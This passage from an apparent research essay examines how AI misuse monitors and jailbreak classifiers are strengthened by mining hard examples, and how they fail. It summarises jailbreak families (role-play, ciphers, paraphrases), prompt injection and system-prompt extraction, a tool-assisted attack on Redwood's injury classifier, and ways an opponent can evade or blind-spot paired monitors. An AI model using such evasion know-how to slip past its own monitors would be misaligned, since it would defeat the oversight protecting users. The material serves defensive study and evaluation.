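A dispute in June 2026 showed how much the breadth of a jailbreak matters. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This makes false positives less annoying, so Anthropic could set the classifiers to flag more. The Hacker News (2026) reports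 that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a handover, counting correct flags, and that an outside bounty program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the UK institute had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak.

Days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to comply. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's statement that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak that was narrow and not universal. Even a narrow jailbreak is a failure if the standard is that no attack may succeed, but judging it by the cost of evasion requires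 knowing how much harm it makes possible and how quickly the developer can close it.

Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to propose a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because it saw no agreed way for developers and governments to describe a jailbreak. It also opened a program for researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. These reports supply hard positives that Anthropic would struggle to find in its own traffic.

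### Closing a gap after one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on how quickly a developer can close a gap once somebody reports it. They tried to block a whole family of attacks after seeing one member of it, rather than stop every attack in advance.

The researchers tested six published jailbreak methods against three language models of the time, each guarded by a classifier that read the prompts. The developer saw one successful attack from each method. A language model summarized how the attack worked and wrote up to 1,000 imitations with other harmful goals. The researchers then retrained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it refused as many prompts as before.

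Attacks that used the same methods became more than 240 times less likely to succeed. The researchers also tested a variant of each method that the classifier had not trained on, for instance one with a different code for disguising text, and the success rate of these variants fell more than 15-fold. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Retraining on copies of the one observed attack left an average success rate of 12% across both kinds of test, while using 1,000 imitations per method lowered it to about 1.3%.

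As an alternative defense, the researchers had a language model write text patterns that matched the observed attacks. The patterns also worked well against the original methods but much less well against the variants, so a developer who tested them only on the original methods would have overestimated their effectiveness.

The results support the idea that retraining a classifier once can block many attacks, at least when those attacks are closely related. But Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, and nobody searched for a new attack on the retrained classifier. The experiment therefore measures how much of an attack family the retraining covers, not how long it would take to find another family that succeeds.

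It also assumes that the developer learns of the successful attack soon after it happens, perhaps because a slower and better monitor checks old conversations or because an honest researcher reports it. Peng and colleagues note that even a fast response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause great harm. A fast response works best when an evader needs a long series of answers, or tries an attack on something minor before using it for something serious. Sangfor's commercial system has a turnaround of 16 to 24 hours, which suggests that retraining need not take long, though any delay in noticing the attack adds to that time.

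### When reacting is nearly as good as planning

Many security experts criticize reacting to attacks as chasing one bug after another. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved that, under certain conditions, reacting is almost as good as planning ahead with perfect information.

In their model, a defender divides a budget B among the steps that an attack might use. If d(e) is the spending on step e and w(e) measures how hard that step is to defend, an attack a costs the attacker

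cost(a, d) = Σ d(e)/w(e),

summed over the steps in the attack. Barth and colleagues measure the attacker's incentive either by profit, which is payoff minus cost, or by the return on attack, which is payoff divided by cost. The defender does not try to make attacks impossible, only unattractive.

After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget towards the steps it used. When all steps are equally hard to defend (w = 1), a step that has featured in s attacks gets a share of the budget proportional to (1/β)^s, where β lies between 0 and 1. Suppose attackers have used family A three times and family B once. With β = 0.8, A gets 61% of the budget and B gets 39%. With β = 0.1, A gets 99%, and the attacker can switch to an almost undefended B. A defender with such a low β overreacts, like a developer who retrains only on the latest attack. Barth and colleagues let β rise towards 1 over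 time, so each new attack shifts the budget less.

They compare this defender with one who knows every possible attack in advance but must choose a single division of the budget and keep it. Over T attacks, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against the best fixed defense by at most

B · √(ln E / 2T) + B · (ln E + W)/T,

where E is the number of possible steps and W is the average of 1/w. For 50 attack families, each a single step with w = 1, the excess is at most 19% of B after 100 attacks and 5% after 1,000. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender has divided the budget. The reactive defender also has an advantage: it spends nothing on attacks that nobody attempts.

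The proof assumes that the defender can reallocate the budget freely and that no single attack is catastrophic, because the defender has to survive long enough to learn. These conditions fit spam or ordinary fraud better than attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The defender must also observe every attack afterwards, which a monitor's developer often cannot do.

Retraining also differs from moving money, because a classifier may learn to stop a new family without getting worse at the old ones. That would make reacting more attractive than in the model. But the theorem compares reacting with the best fixed defense, and if the budget is too small for 50 families, even that defense may leave attackers with a good profit. The theorem shows that a patient defender loses little by reacting, but not whether either defender is safe.

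### Keeping up with cheaper AI

The cost of evasion also depends on factors other than the monitor. If evaders use AI to search for gaps, the search gets cheaper as AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

Suppose that finding a gap currently takes $10,000 worth of AI work and that each round of mining doubles the amount of work required. Without any mining, the same search would cost about $770 a year later. Two rounds would bring the price to about $3,100, and four to about $12,300. To stand still, the developer needs r rounds a year, where

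2^r = 13, so r = log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7,

or one round every 99 days. In general, if AI work becomes k times cheaper each year and each round multiplies the search by m, the developer needs ln k / ln m rounds. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in prices at 5- to 10-fold a year, which would make the task easier.

| Each round multiplies the search by | Rounds a year if AI gets 5 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | 13 times cheaper |
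|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8.8 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The effect of each round of mining matters at least as much as the price of AI. If each round raises the cost of evasion by only 20%, a developer needs a round every 26 days to keep up with the fastest rate of decline in AI prices, which is demanding but feasible if retraining takes a day.

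The example assumes that AI does all the searching. If skilled people do part of it, that part does not become 13 times cheaper, and the developer has more time. The example also assumes that prices for finding attacks fall as fast as prices for passing benchmarks, and that computing is the only obstacle. An evader still has to send attempts to the monitored system, and cheaper AI does not help someone whose account the developer has closed. Lower prices also help the developer, who can run a larger search for hard positives on the same budget before evaders find them.

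The UK institute measured a fortyfold increase over six months, far more than the 3.6-fold fall in prices over the same period at Epoch AI's rate, but the increase was in an expert's hours, not AI work. In Anthropic's tests, the number of queries per high-risk vulnerability rose only about 3.7-fold from the oldest system to the newest. That figure is very uncertain, and changes other than mining contributed to the rise.

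The most doubtful assumption is that every round doubles the search an attacker needs. If the first rounds remove the easiest attacks and later ones achieve less, m falls towards 1 and the number of rounds required grows without limit. The *FORK* guardrail was no harder to attack after its third update than after its first, and at that rate no retraining schedule would keep up.

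## Whether the mined pool covers what evaders will do

Another round of mining helps mainly against evasions that resemble something in the mined pool, the set of hard examples the developer has collected and trained on. The three views first disagree about this coverage. People who think mining makes a monitor robust expect the pool to eventually include examples of nearly every attack family. Those who think an adaptive opponent breaks the analogy expect evaders to keep finding new attacks outside the pool. On the cost view, a gap in the pool matters less the harder it is to find.

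### How an attack gets into the pool

An attack enters the pool only if a search finds it and a reviewer then recognizes it as harmful. Both steps favor some families of attacks over others. Suppose a monitor misses 100 role-play attacks and 100 attacks written in a cipher. The developer's search program rarely tries ciphers, so it finds 50 of the role-play attacks and 5 of the cipher attacks. Reviewers recognize 45 of the 50 as harmful, but only 2 of the 5, because the ciphers are hard to read. The pool now holds 45 role-play attacks and 2 cipher attacks, although the monitor missed equal numbers of each. If the developer sets aside part of the pool as a test set, it will contain few or no cipher attacks, so the monitor will score well even if it still misses them.

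A pool can also be large without being varied. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors on a public collection of attacks from twelve families. In one family, all the prompts contained the same request and differed mostly in the text attached to it. A detector could do well on them by recognizing that one request, so the researchers built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

Labeling errors can remove many successful attacks from the mined pool. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used an automated grader to decide whether attacks on a language model had succeeded. A person then checked 618 of the responses, mostly ones the grader had left undecided, and counted 494 successful attacks. The grader had marked only 342 of these as successful. A mining loop that relied on this grader would leave out the other 152 or, worse, add them as negatives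 and train the monitor to let them through.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety organization Redwood Research tried to eliminate a text classifier's failures by mining examples it got wrong and training on them. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophic behavior. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed the next one, and the classifier had to flag any continuation in which a character got hurt.

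The classifier started with 166,210 labeled snippets based on fan fiction, about 10% of them with an injury. The researchers then added examples from three kinds of attack:

1. Contractors wrote injuries by hand that the classifier scored below 0.05, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier let through.
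3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a software tool, which gave 4,904 more. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much they would lower it.

Separate labelers then checked the paraphrases and found an injury in only 21% of them. The biggest batch in the pool therefore consisted mostly of harmless sentences that the classifier had correctly passed.

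| | Before mining | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations wrongly flagged | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Mining doubled the time people needed to find a failure. Training on examples from the first two attacks also slowed the tool-assisted attack before the classifier had trained on any examples from it, so the attacks had something in common. But the snippets that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as well, because they exploited weaknesses that all three rounds of mining had missed.

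The random sample provides little evidence about whether mining helped, because 2 misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. The miss rate was low even before mining, partly because the researchers set a very low threshold for rejecting sentences. That threshold rejected a quarter of harmless sentences, which was acceptable because a story generator can propose another. A misuse monitor with the same false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 250,000 of every million harmless exchanges.

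In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Daniel Ziegler wrote that Redwood's first announcement of the project had been too positive. After the paper came out, a researcher took about 40 minutes with the tool to produce a scene in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave the scene a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

Ziegler largely attributes the result to the examples in the pool. Redwood had told the contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote ambiguous cases, such as a hint that somebody had died the day before. The pool therefore contained few of the blatant injuries that mattered most. Many contractors also reused the same simple tricks, because the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning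 to spot signs of these attacks. The slower times without the tool are only weak evidence against this, since the pool included handwritten examples too.

Coverage was probably not the only problem. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the classifier still passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held out for validation, although most of them contained injuries. Ziegler attributes this to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 mined examples. A larger classifier might have learned more from the same pool.

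### Leaving one family out

A developer can get an idea of how a monitor will do on attacks outside its pool by leaving one attack family out of training and comparing recall on that family with recall on the rest, at the same false positive rate. Suppose a monitor trained on every family catches 95% of both role-play attacks and ciphers. Retrained without role-play, it still catches 90% of role-play attacks, so training on the other families was nearly enough. But it catches only 30% of ciphers when they are the family left out, which means it had caught most of them only because somebody had thought to include ciphers in training. The next unknown family could resemble either of these.

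The result depends on how the developer divides attacks into families. Three of the twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* are persuasive paraphrases, each written by a different language model. Training on two of these families and testing on the third would be a very easy test.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, left out whole datasets instead. He trained linear probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. He measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUC was 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts and 0.912 on prompts from a dataset the probe had never seen. The probe would therefore rank 4 of every 1,000 such pairs in the wrong order on familiar data and 88 on unfamiliar data.

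The results behind this average vary widely. Among the unseen datasets that contain only attacks, recall ranged from 43% to 99%. The dataset with 99% recall consists of attacks hidden in the data that an agent reads, but a probe on a smaller language model caught none of them. When Fomin left out a collection of harmless emails from the company Enron, the probe wrongly flagged 17% of them, so a developer who mines hard negatives from only one kind of traffic may get many false alarms on other kinds.

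Fomin's explanation is that the probes partly learned to recognize where a prompt came from. Many of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so knowing the source is enough to know the label. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. A monitor trained on a mined pool could also learn to recognize the source if most of the pool's positives come from one red-teaming program with a recognizable style. Fomin adds that he did not test adaptive attackers, who might reduce accuracy more than the unseen datasets did.

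### Public monitors on new prompts

Developers of publicly available monitors rarely retrain them with one family left out, but outsiders can test them on newly written prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten such monitors on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 created for the study. Many of the new prompts present a request as research or company business. The table gives the results for six of the monitors.

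| Monitor | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Accuracy on all harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |

The columns for public and new prompts are not directly comparable, because the public set includes about 500 harmless prompts and the new set only 10. Based on Young's totals, Qwen3Guard must have flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts does not explain the drop.

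The last two monitors in the table had the smallest drops, which Young treats as the best sign that a monitor generalizes. But they did poorly on the public prompts too, and they handled only about two thirds of harmless prompts correctly. A monitor that flagged everything would score 93% on the new set. Some of the labels are also debatable, such as the one for a new prompt that asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a good monitor should probably let through. The direction of Young's result is convincing, but part of the drop may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

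Other recent tests found almost no drop. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that adjusts some of a language model's internal components instead of adding a separate monitor. The defense rejected 96.58% of attacks when trained on plain harmful requests and two kinds of disguised attack, and 96.44% when its harmful examples were all plain requests. This is some evidence that defenses can cope with unfamiliar attack families, but not that mining helps them do so, since adding the disguised attacks made almost no difference.

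*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn and reported an average recall of 99.98% on the held-out family, with no false positives. All four families are attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. That is a narrow target, like Sung and Poggio's frontal faces, whereas a misuse monitor has to recognize many kinds of harm.

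### A handful of positives

Gaps in the pool would matter less if a monitor could learn a new family from very few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam emails and a language model's dishonest answers, using 1 to 10 positive examples. Some probes got an equal number of negatives, and others got all the negatives available (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

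The extra negatives raised AUC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best types of probe. Recall at a false positive rate of 1% rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC nearly disappeared. Since harmless traffic is plentiful, adding them is an easy way to get more out of the first few examples of a new attack.

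However, the test emails came from the same collection as the training emails. On text messages, the extra negatives lowered the spam probes' recall by 3 points when positives were scarce and by 6 points when there were more. A large supply of negatives helps a probe detect more positives like those in its training data, but apparently does not make up for kinds of positives missing from that data.

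Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more positive examples. Doubling the number of positives this way worked about as well as doubling it with real examples. Increasing the number 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated text. Peng and colleagues got much better results with up to 1,000 imitations of a single jailbreak, perhaps because each imitation had a different harmful goal.

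### Attacks that two monitors both miss

Leaving a family out can reveal weaknesses only in known families. To estimate how many attacks nobody has noticed, a developer can borrow a method from ecologists, who estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two monitors watch the same traffic. Monitor A catches 40 attacks and monitor B catches 30, and 20 of these are the same. Monitor B therefore caught 20 of A's 40, or half. If B also catches half of all attacks, its 30 must be half of the total, so there are about 60. In general, if A catches a attacks, B catches b, and both catch m, the estimated total is

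N = ab / m = 40 · 30 / 20 = 60.

The two monitors together caught 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different attacks out of an estimated 60, which leaves about 10 that both missed. Someone has to confirm every catch before making this estimate, because false alarms that only one monitor raises would inflate it.

The calculation assumes that an attack that gets past A is no more likely than any other to get past B. If there were also 40 attacks in a cipher that neither monitor can read, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 10 missed attacks, but the true number would be 50.

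This estimate can be far too low even if the monitors don't completely share a blind spot. Suppose there are 100 attacks, of which 40 are easy and 60 are hard. Each monitor catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and within each group the two monitors err independently. On average, each catches 36 + 6 = 42 attacks, and both catch 32.4 + 0.6 = 33 of the same ones. The estimated total is 42 · 42 / 33, or about 53. Since the monitors caught 51 different attacks between them, the developer would conclude that both had missed only about two, when they had both missed 49.

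Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how different seven safeguards for a language model are by testing them all on the same 800 attack prompts. One safeguard, a separate language model that checks prompts and answers, blocked 786. Of the other six, one blocked 30, another blocked 7, and four blocked none. If those 7 were all among the 30, applying the formula to these two safeguards would give an estimate of 30 attacks in total, with none missed by both, when there were actually 800.

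A wrong estimate also looks just like a right one. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied the method to three incomplete records of what AI agents had done. When simulated gaps removed log entries independently, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions 95% of the time. When he made the loss a fifth higher for actions that one of the three records could not show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider. The method can work under good conditions, as it did in 269 of 277 usable runs on a live test system. But a developer has to judge from the design of the monitors whether their errors are independent, and an opponent who tests attacks against both monitors will make those errors dependent.

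### No misses in 3,000 trials

A developer whose monitor has missed nothing in a test may want to know how high the true miss rate could still be. If the monitor misses a share p of attacks, the chance of seeing no miss in n random trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if the monitor misses none of 3,000 random attacks, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. The rule also applies to false alarms. The study of system-prompt attacks found no false positives among the roughly 1,000 harmless prompts in each test, but that result still allows a false positive rate of up to 0.3%, or about 3,000 false flags per million exchanges.

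Getting 3,000 randomly sampled attacks is difficult. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, somebody would have to read 30 million exchanges to find 3,000 harmful ones. If the developer tests on collected attacks instead, the bound applies only to that collection.

The more serious problem is that an opponent chooses attacks rather than drawing them at random. Suppose one attack in 10,000 uses a cipher that always gets past the monitor. A random sample of 3,000 attacks has a 74% chance of containing none of these, and the 0.1% bound on the miss rate is correct for current traffic. But someone who discovers the cipher can use it every time, and the monitor will miss all of those attacks. If the discovery spreads, the overall miss rate will rise even though the monitor has not changed. Redwood's classifier, for example, missed fewer than one in a thousand random injuries, but people with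 the right tool could still find a miss in under half an hour.

### A fresh attack after every round

None of these measurements includes an opponent who searches for gaps in the monitor being tested. Testing coverage requires a fresh attack after every round of mining. A team that did not help build the pool would attack the newest monitor by any method it chose, with the same number of queries each time, and count the different methods that got through. The developer would hold the false positive rate constant so the monitor could not improve just by flagging more. Comparing it with a second monitor, retrained each time on an equal number of ordinary examples, would show how much of any improvement was due to mining.

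If mining makes monitors robust, the count should fall almost to zero and stay there even when the team gets a bigger budget. A count that hardly changes from round to round would be evidence that the analogy fails. If mining only makes evasion more expensive, the count should fall, but a large enough budget should raise it again.

The budget has to be big enough to produce a useful number of successes at the start. If the monitor had not improved, a drop from 4 successful methods to 2 would still happen about a third of the time, and a drop from 20 to 10 about 5% of the time. Counting queries is also safer than counting hours. Sharma and colleagues relied partly on testers' self-reported hours, which they warn may be too high.

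A developer who repeats the same attack every time can overestimate how well a safeguard works. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used a program that searched for effective combinations of stock sentences, their strongest safeguard cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. They then switched to a language model that rewrote its own prompts, which succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

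Parts of such a test already exist. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates an attack program under a fixed query budget and scores each successful prompt by how much it differs from known attacks. That score could show whether later successes come from new families or from variations on old ones. Redwood came close to the full test in 2022, when contractors spent about equal time attacking four versions of the classifier without knowing which version they faced. But the contractors used the same tool that had produced many of the training examples, so the doubled times show how well mining worked against attacks made with that tool. A team with different methods might have found the final version no harder to fool than the first.

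## Whether training on mined examples harms the monitor elsewhere

Training on mined examples can make a monitor better at catching the attacks in the mined pool but worse on other inputs. Some of the pool's labels may be wrong, which would teach the monitor those errors. The examples may also carry traces of how they were produced, and the monitor may learn to detect those traces instead of harm. Attacks make up a much larger share of the pool than of real traffic, so the monitor's scores may overestimate the probability of an attack in real traffic. A monitor that learns new attacks may also lose recall on old ones.

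### Ten rounds of HASTE

In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) ran a mining loop at the security company Palo Alto Networks against a public detector of prompt injections. These are instructions that an attacker slips into a language model's input to override the developer's. HASTE stands for Hard-negative Attack Sample Training Engine, but its "hard negatives" are attacks that the detector missed, so they are hard positives.

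The researchers collected about 4,500 attack prompts, set 1,000 aside for testing, and used the rest as seeds. Each round had four steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads five example attacks and writes a new one.
2. GPT-4o answers the new prompt, and a second model scores the exchange from 1 (harmless) to 10. Prompts with low scores drop out.
3. In some versions, software alters the prompts by paraphrasing them, changing their capitals and punctuation, or wrapping them in another format.
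4. The detector classifies these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts, altered in the same way. Attacks that it misses can serve as examples in the next round.

Without mining, all five examples in step 1 came from the seeds. Balanced mining used three seeds and two missed attacks, and aggressive mining used only missed attacks.

Chen and colleagues first left the detector unchanged and measured how well the new prompts fooled it. Its accuracy started at 95.9%. After ten rounds it was 93.5% without mining, 66.2% with paraphrasing alone, 55.2% with aggressive mining alone, and 31.8% with both. Nearly all of the drop came in the first round. Missed attacks probably don't fully explain the drop to 31.8%. If half of the test prompts were harmless, as the description of the loop implies, a detector that missed every attack but raised no false alarms would still score 50%. To score 31.8%,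 it would also have to flag many harmless prompts.

They then retrained the detector after five and ten rounds and tested it on held-out prompts from outside the loop.

| Training prompts | Accuracy after 5 rounds | Accuracy after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| No mining | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| No mining, paraphrased | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Balanced mining | 92.8% | 93.7% |
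| Balanced mining, all alterations | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| Aggressive mining | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Aggressive mining, paraphrased | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Aggressive mining, all alterations | 92.9% | 93.0% |

The main benefit of mining was that it achieved in five rounds what plain generation achieved in ten, but paraphrasing without mining was just as fast. Mined prompts cut the original detector's accuracy to 31.8%, while paraphrased prompts cut it only to 66.2%, yet the mined prompts were hardly better for training.

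Chen and colleagues suspect that their held-out test is too easy to reveal the deeper robustness that mining produces. They could have checked by running the loop again on the retrained detectors, but they don't report doing so. The falling accuracies were all measured on the original detector. The experiment therefore shows that mining finds prompts that fool a fixed detector, but not that the retrained detector is harder to fool.

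### Better detection or a more lenient detector

Most of the gain on the held-out test came from fewer false alarms. The detector correctly passed 70.4% of harmless prompts originally and 90.3% after five rounds of balanced mining. Recall on the four attack categories was already between 92.8% and 97.6%, and rose by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Both kinds of error became rarer, so the detector really did improve on these prompts.

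The results were different when the researchers altered the test prompts too:

| | Original detector | Trained on altered prompts, no mining | Balanced mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts passed | 27.6% | 87.4% | 90.3% |
| Obfuscated attacks caught | 94.8% | 93.8% | 90.7% |
| Harmful goals presented as harmless, caught | 97.3% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| Role-play attacks caught | 98.4% | 93.3% | 88.2% |
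| Other attacks caught | 92.1% | 87.4% | 81.9% |

The original detector flagged nearly three quarters of the harmless altered prompts, so its high recall is unimpressive. But with balanced mining, the share of attacks it missed rose from 7.9% to 18.1% for "other" attacks and from 1.6% to 11.8% for role-play. Training on altered prompts without mining had a similar but smaller effect, so mining was not the only cause. The exact figures also need caution, because Chen and colleagues give identical breakdowns for balanced mining with and without alterations, although the two versions differ in overall accuracy. At least one breakdown is probably wrong.

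Accuracy at one threshold cannot show whether training on mined examples has improved a detector. Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacks and 30% of harmless prompts. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is (95 + 70) / 2 = 82.5%. If the developer raises the threshold so that the detector flags 89% of attacks and 8% of harmless prompts, accuracy rises to (89 + 92) / 2 = 90.5%. Only the threshold has changed, and the detector now misses more than twice as many attacks.

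A fair comparison measures both detectors' recall at the same false positive rate. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) describes such a test, in which the researchers set the threshold at a fixed false positive rate, such as 10%, on one dataset and keep that threshold for every attack. Chen and colleagues do not report recall at matched false positive rates, so on altered prompts their detector may have become better, more lenient, or both.

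The same problem arises when comparing monitors. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), two guardrails rejected 0.06% and 0.17% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard rejected 1.83%. The paper attributes the lower rates to more permissive rules, because Llama Guard also stopped more attacks.

### Wrong labels collect in the pool

Mining can turn a small number of labeling errors into a large share of the mined examples. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 exchanges labeled harmless are actually harmful. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones will flag 900 of the mislabeled exchanges and 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones. If mining collects all of these apparent false alarms, 48% of their labels will be wrong, compared with 1% in the original data.

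The mislabeling gets worse as the monitor improves. If its false positive rate falls to 0.1%, it flags only 99 of the truly harmless exchanges, and about 90% of the pool is mislabeled. Training on that pool would teach the monitor to let attacks through. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) warns of the same effect in models that search for documents. As such a model improves, more of the "irrelevant" documents it ranks highest are relevant ones that nobody labeled.

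An audit from computer vision shows how common these errors can be. Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, collected false alarms from videos without human labels. They reasoned that a real face stays visible for many frames, so a detection that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next is probably an error. They then checked a random sample by hand:

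| | Checked | Truly negative | Ambiguous | Actually a face or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector | 511 | 453 (88.65%) | 42 | 16 |
| Pedestrian detector | 328 | 244 (74%) | 21 | 63 |

Even these imperfect labels were useful. A standard pedestrian detector missed 18.8% of pedestrians after training on the mined negatives, compared with 22.4% after the same amount of extra training without them. In a stronger detector, though, the mined negatives reduced both false alarms and recall, and mined hard positives worked better.

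Training methods that emphasize hard examples also emphasize wrong labels. If an attack has been mislabeled as harmless, a good monitor may give that label a probability of only 0.01. The cross-entropy loss is then about 4.6, which is 44 times the loss on an easy example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9. With focal loss and γ = 2, the ratio rises to about 4,300. Jin and colleagues found that a face detector trained with focal loss got slightly worse when they added their mined examples, and they suspected that wrong labels were the reason.

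HASTE may also have mislabeled some prompts. Its scoring model gives a 1 both to harmless prompts and to obvious attacks that GPT-4o refuses, and 65% of the first generated prompts scored 1. Chen and colleagues give the minimum score for keeping a prompt as 2 in one place and 1 in another. A minimum of 1 would remove nothing, so any harmless prompts that GPT-4o wrote by mistake would have entered the pool as attacks.

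Relabeling the mined examples before training on them fixes this, and it takes much less work than checking all the data. In the example with 100,000 exchanges, a reviewer would read only the 1,890 that the monitor flagged. Redwood's labelers relabeled the paraphrases in the injury project, most of which contained no injury. Reviewers of hard positives must recognize disguised attacks, so checking may take more skill than it did for faces.

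### Why FaceNet skipped the hardest negatives

Some researchers avoid the hardest examples altogether. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to recognize people by turning each photograph into a point, with photographs of the same person close together. They used the same kind of triplet loss as Simko and colleagues, with a margin of 0.2:

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2),

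where a and p show one person, n shows someone else, and d is a squared distance. The hardest negative is the n closest to a.

Schroff and colleagues argued that mislabeled and poor-quality photographs would dominate the hardest examples. If a photograph of the same person as the anchor photograph a carries the wrong name, the network will rightly place it close to a, and the mining loop will pick it as the hardest negative.

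They also found that the hardest negatives could make the network collapse, mapping every photograph to the same point. Suppose that d(a, p) is 0.5 and the hardest negative is at a distance of 0.3, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4. If all photographs mapped to the same point, both distances would be 0 and the loss would be only 0.2. Training can therefore halve the loss by making the network unable to tell people apart.

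Schroff and colleagues instead chose "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther away than p but still within the margin:

d(a, p) < d(a, n) < d(a, p) + 0.2.

In the example, these are the negatives between 0.5 and 0.7. Their loss is always below 0.2, so a collapse would raise the loss. This rule would also skip a mislabeled photograph at 0.1.

Later work found that the hardest negatives are not always harmful. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) contrasts FaceNet, which chose negatives from batches of thousands of photographs, with a later study that used batches of 72. In the small batches, the hardest negatives worked best and caused no collapse, presumably because the hardest of 72 is rarely as extreme as the hardest of thousands. *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) made training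 on the hardest negatives work by changing the loss.

Collapse is a smaller concern for an ordinary monitor, which learns from labels rather than distances between pairs, but the argument about labels still applies. If an exchange labeled harmless gets a score of 0.99, either the monitor has made one of its worst errors or the label is wrong. Discarding all such cases would waste some of the most useful examples, so it makes more sense to have someone check the labels first.

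### Learning how an example was made

Correct labels are not enough if the monitor can guess them from something irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in search models trained to rank a relevant document above irrelevant ones. For each query, they used 15 mined negatives (real documents that looked relevant but weren't) and added three negatives that a language model had written. The table gives a ranking score from 0 to 100 on four benchmarks.

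| Negatives used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
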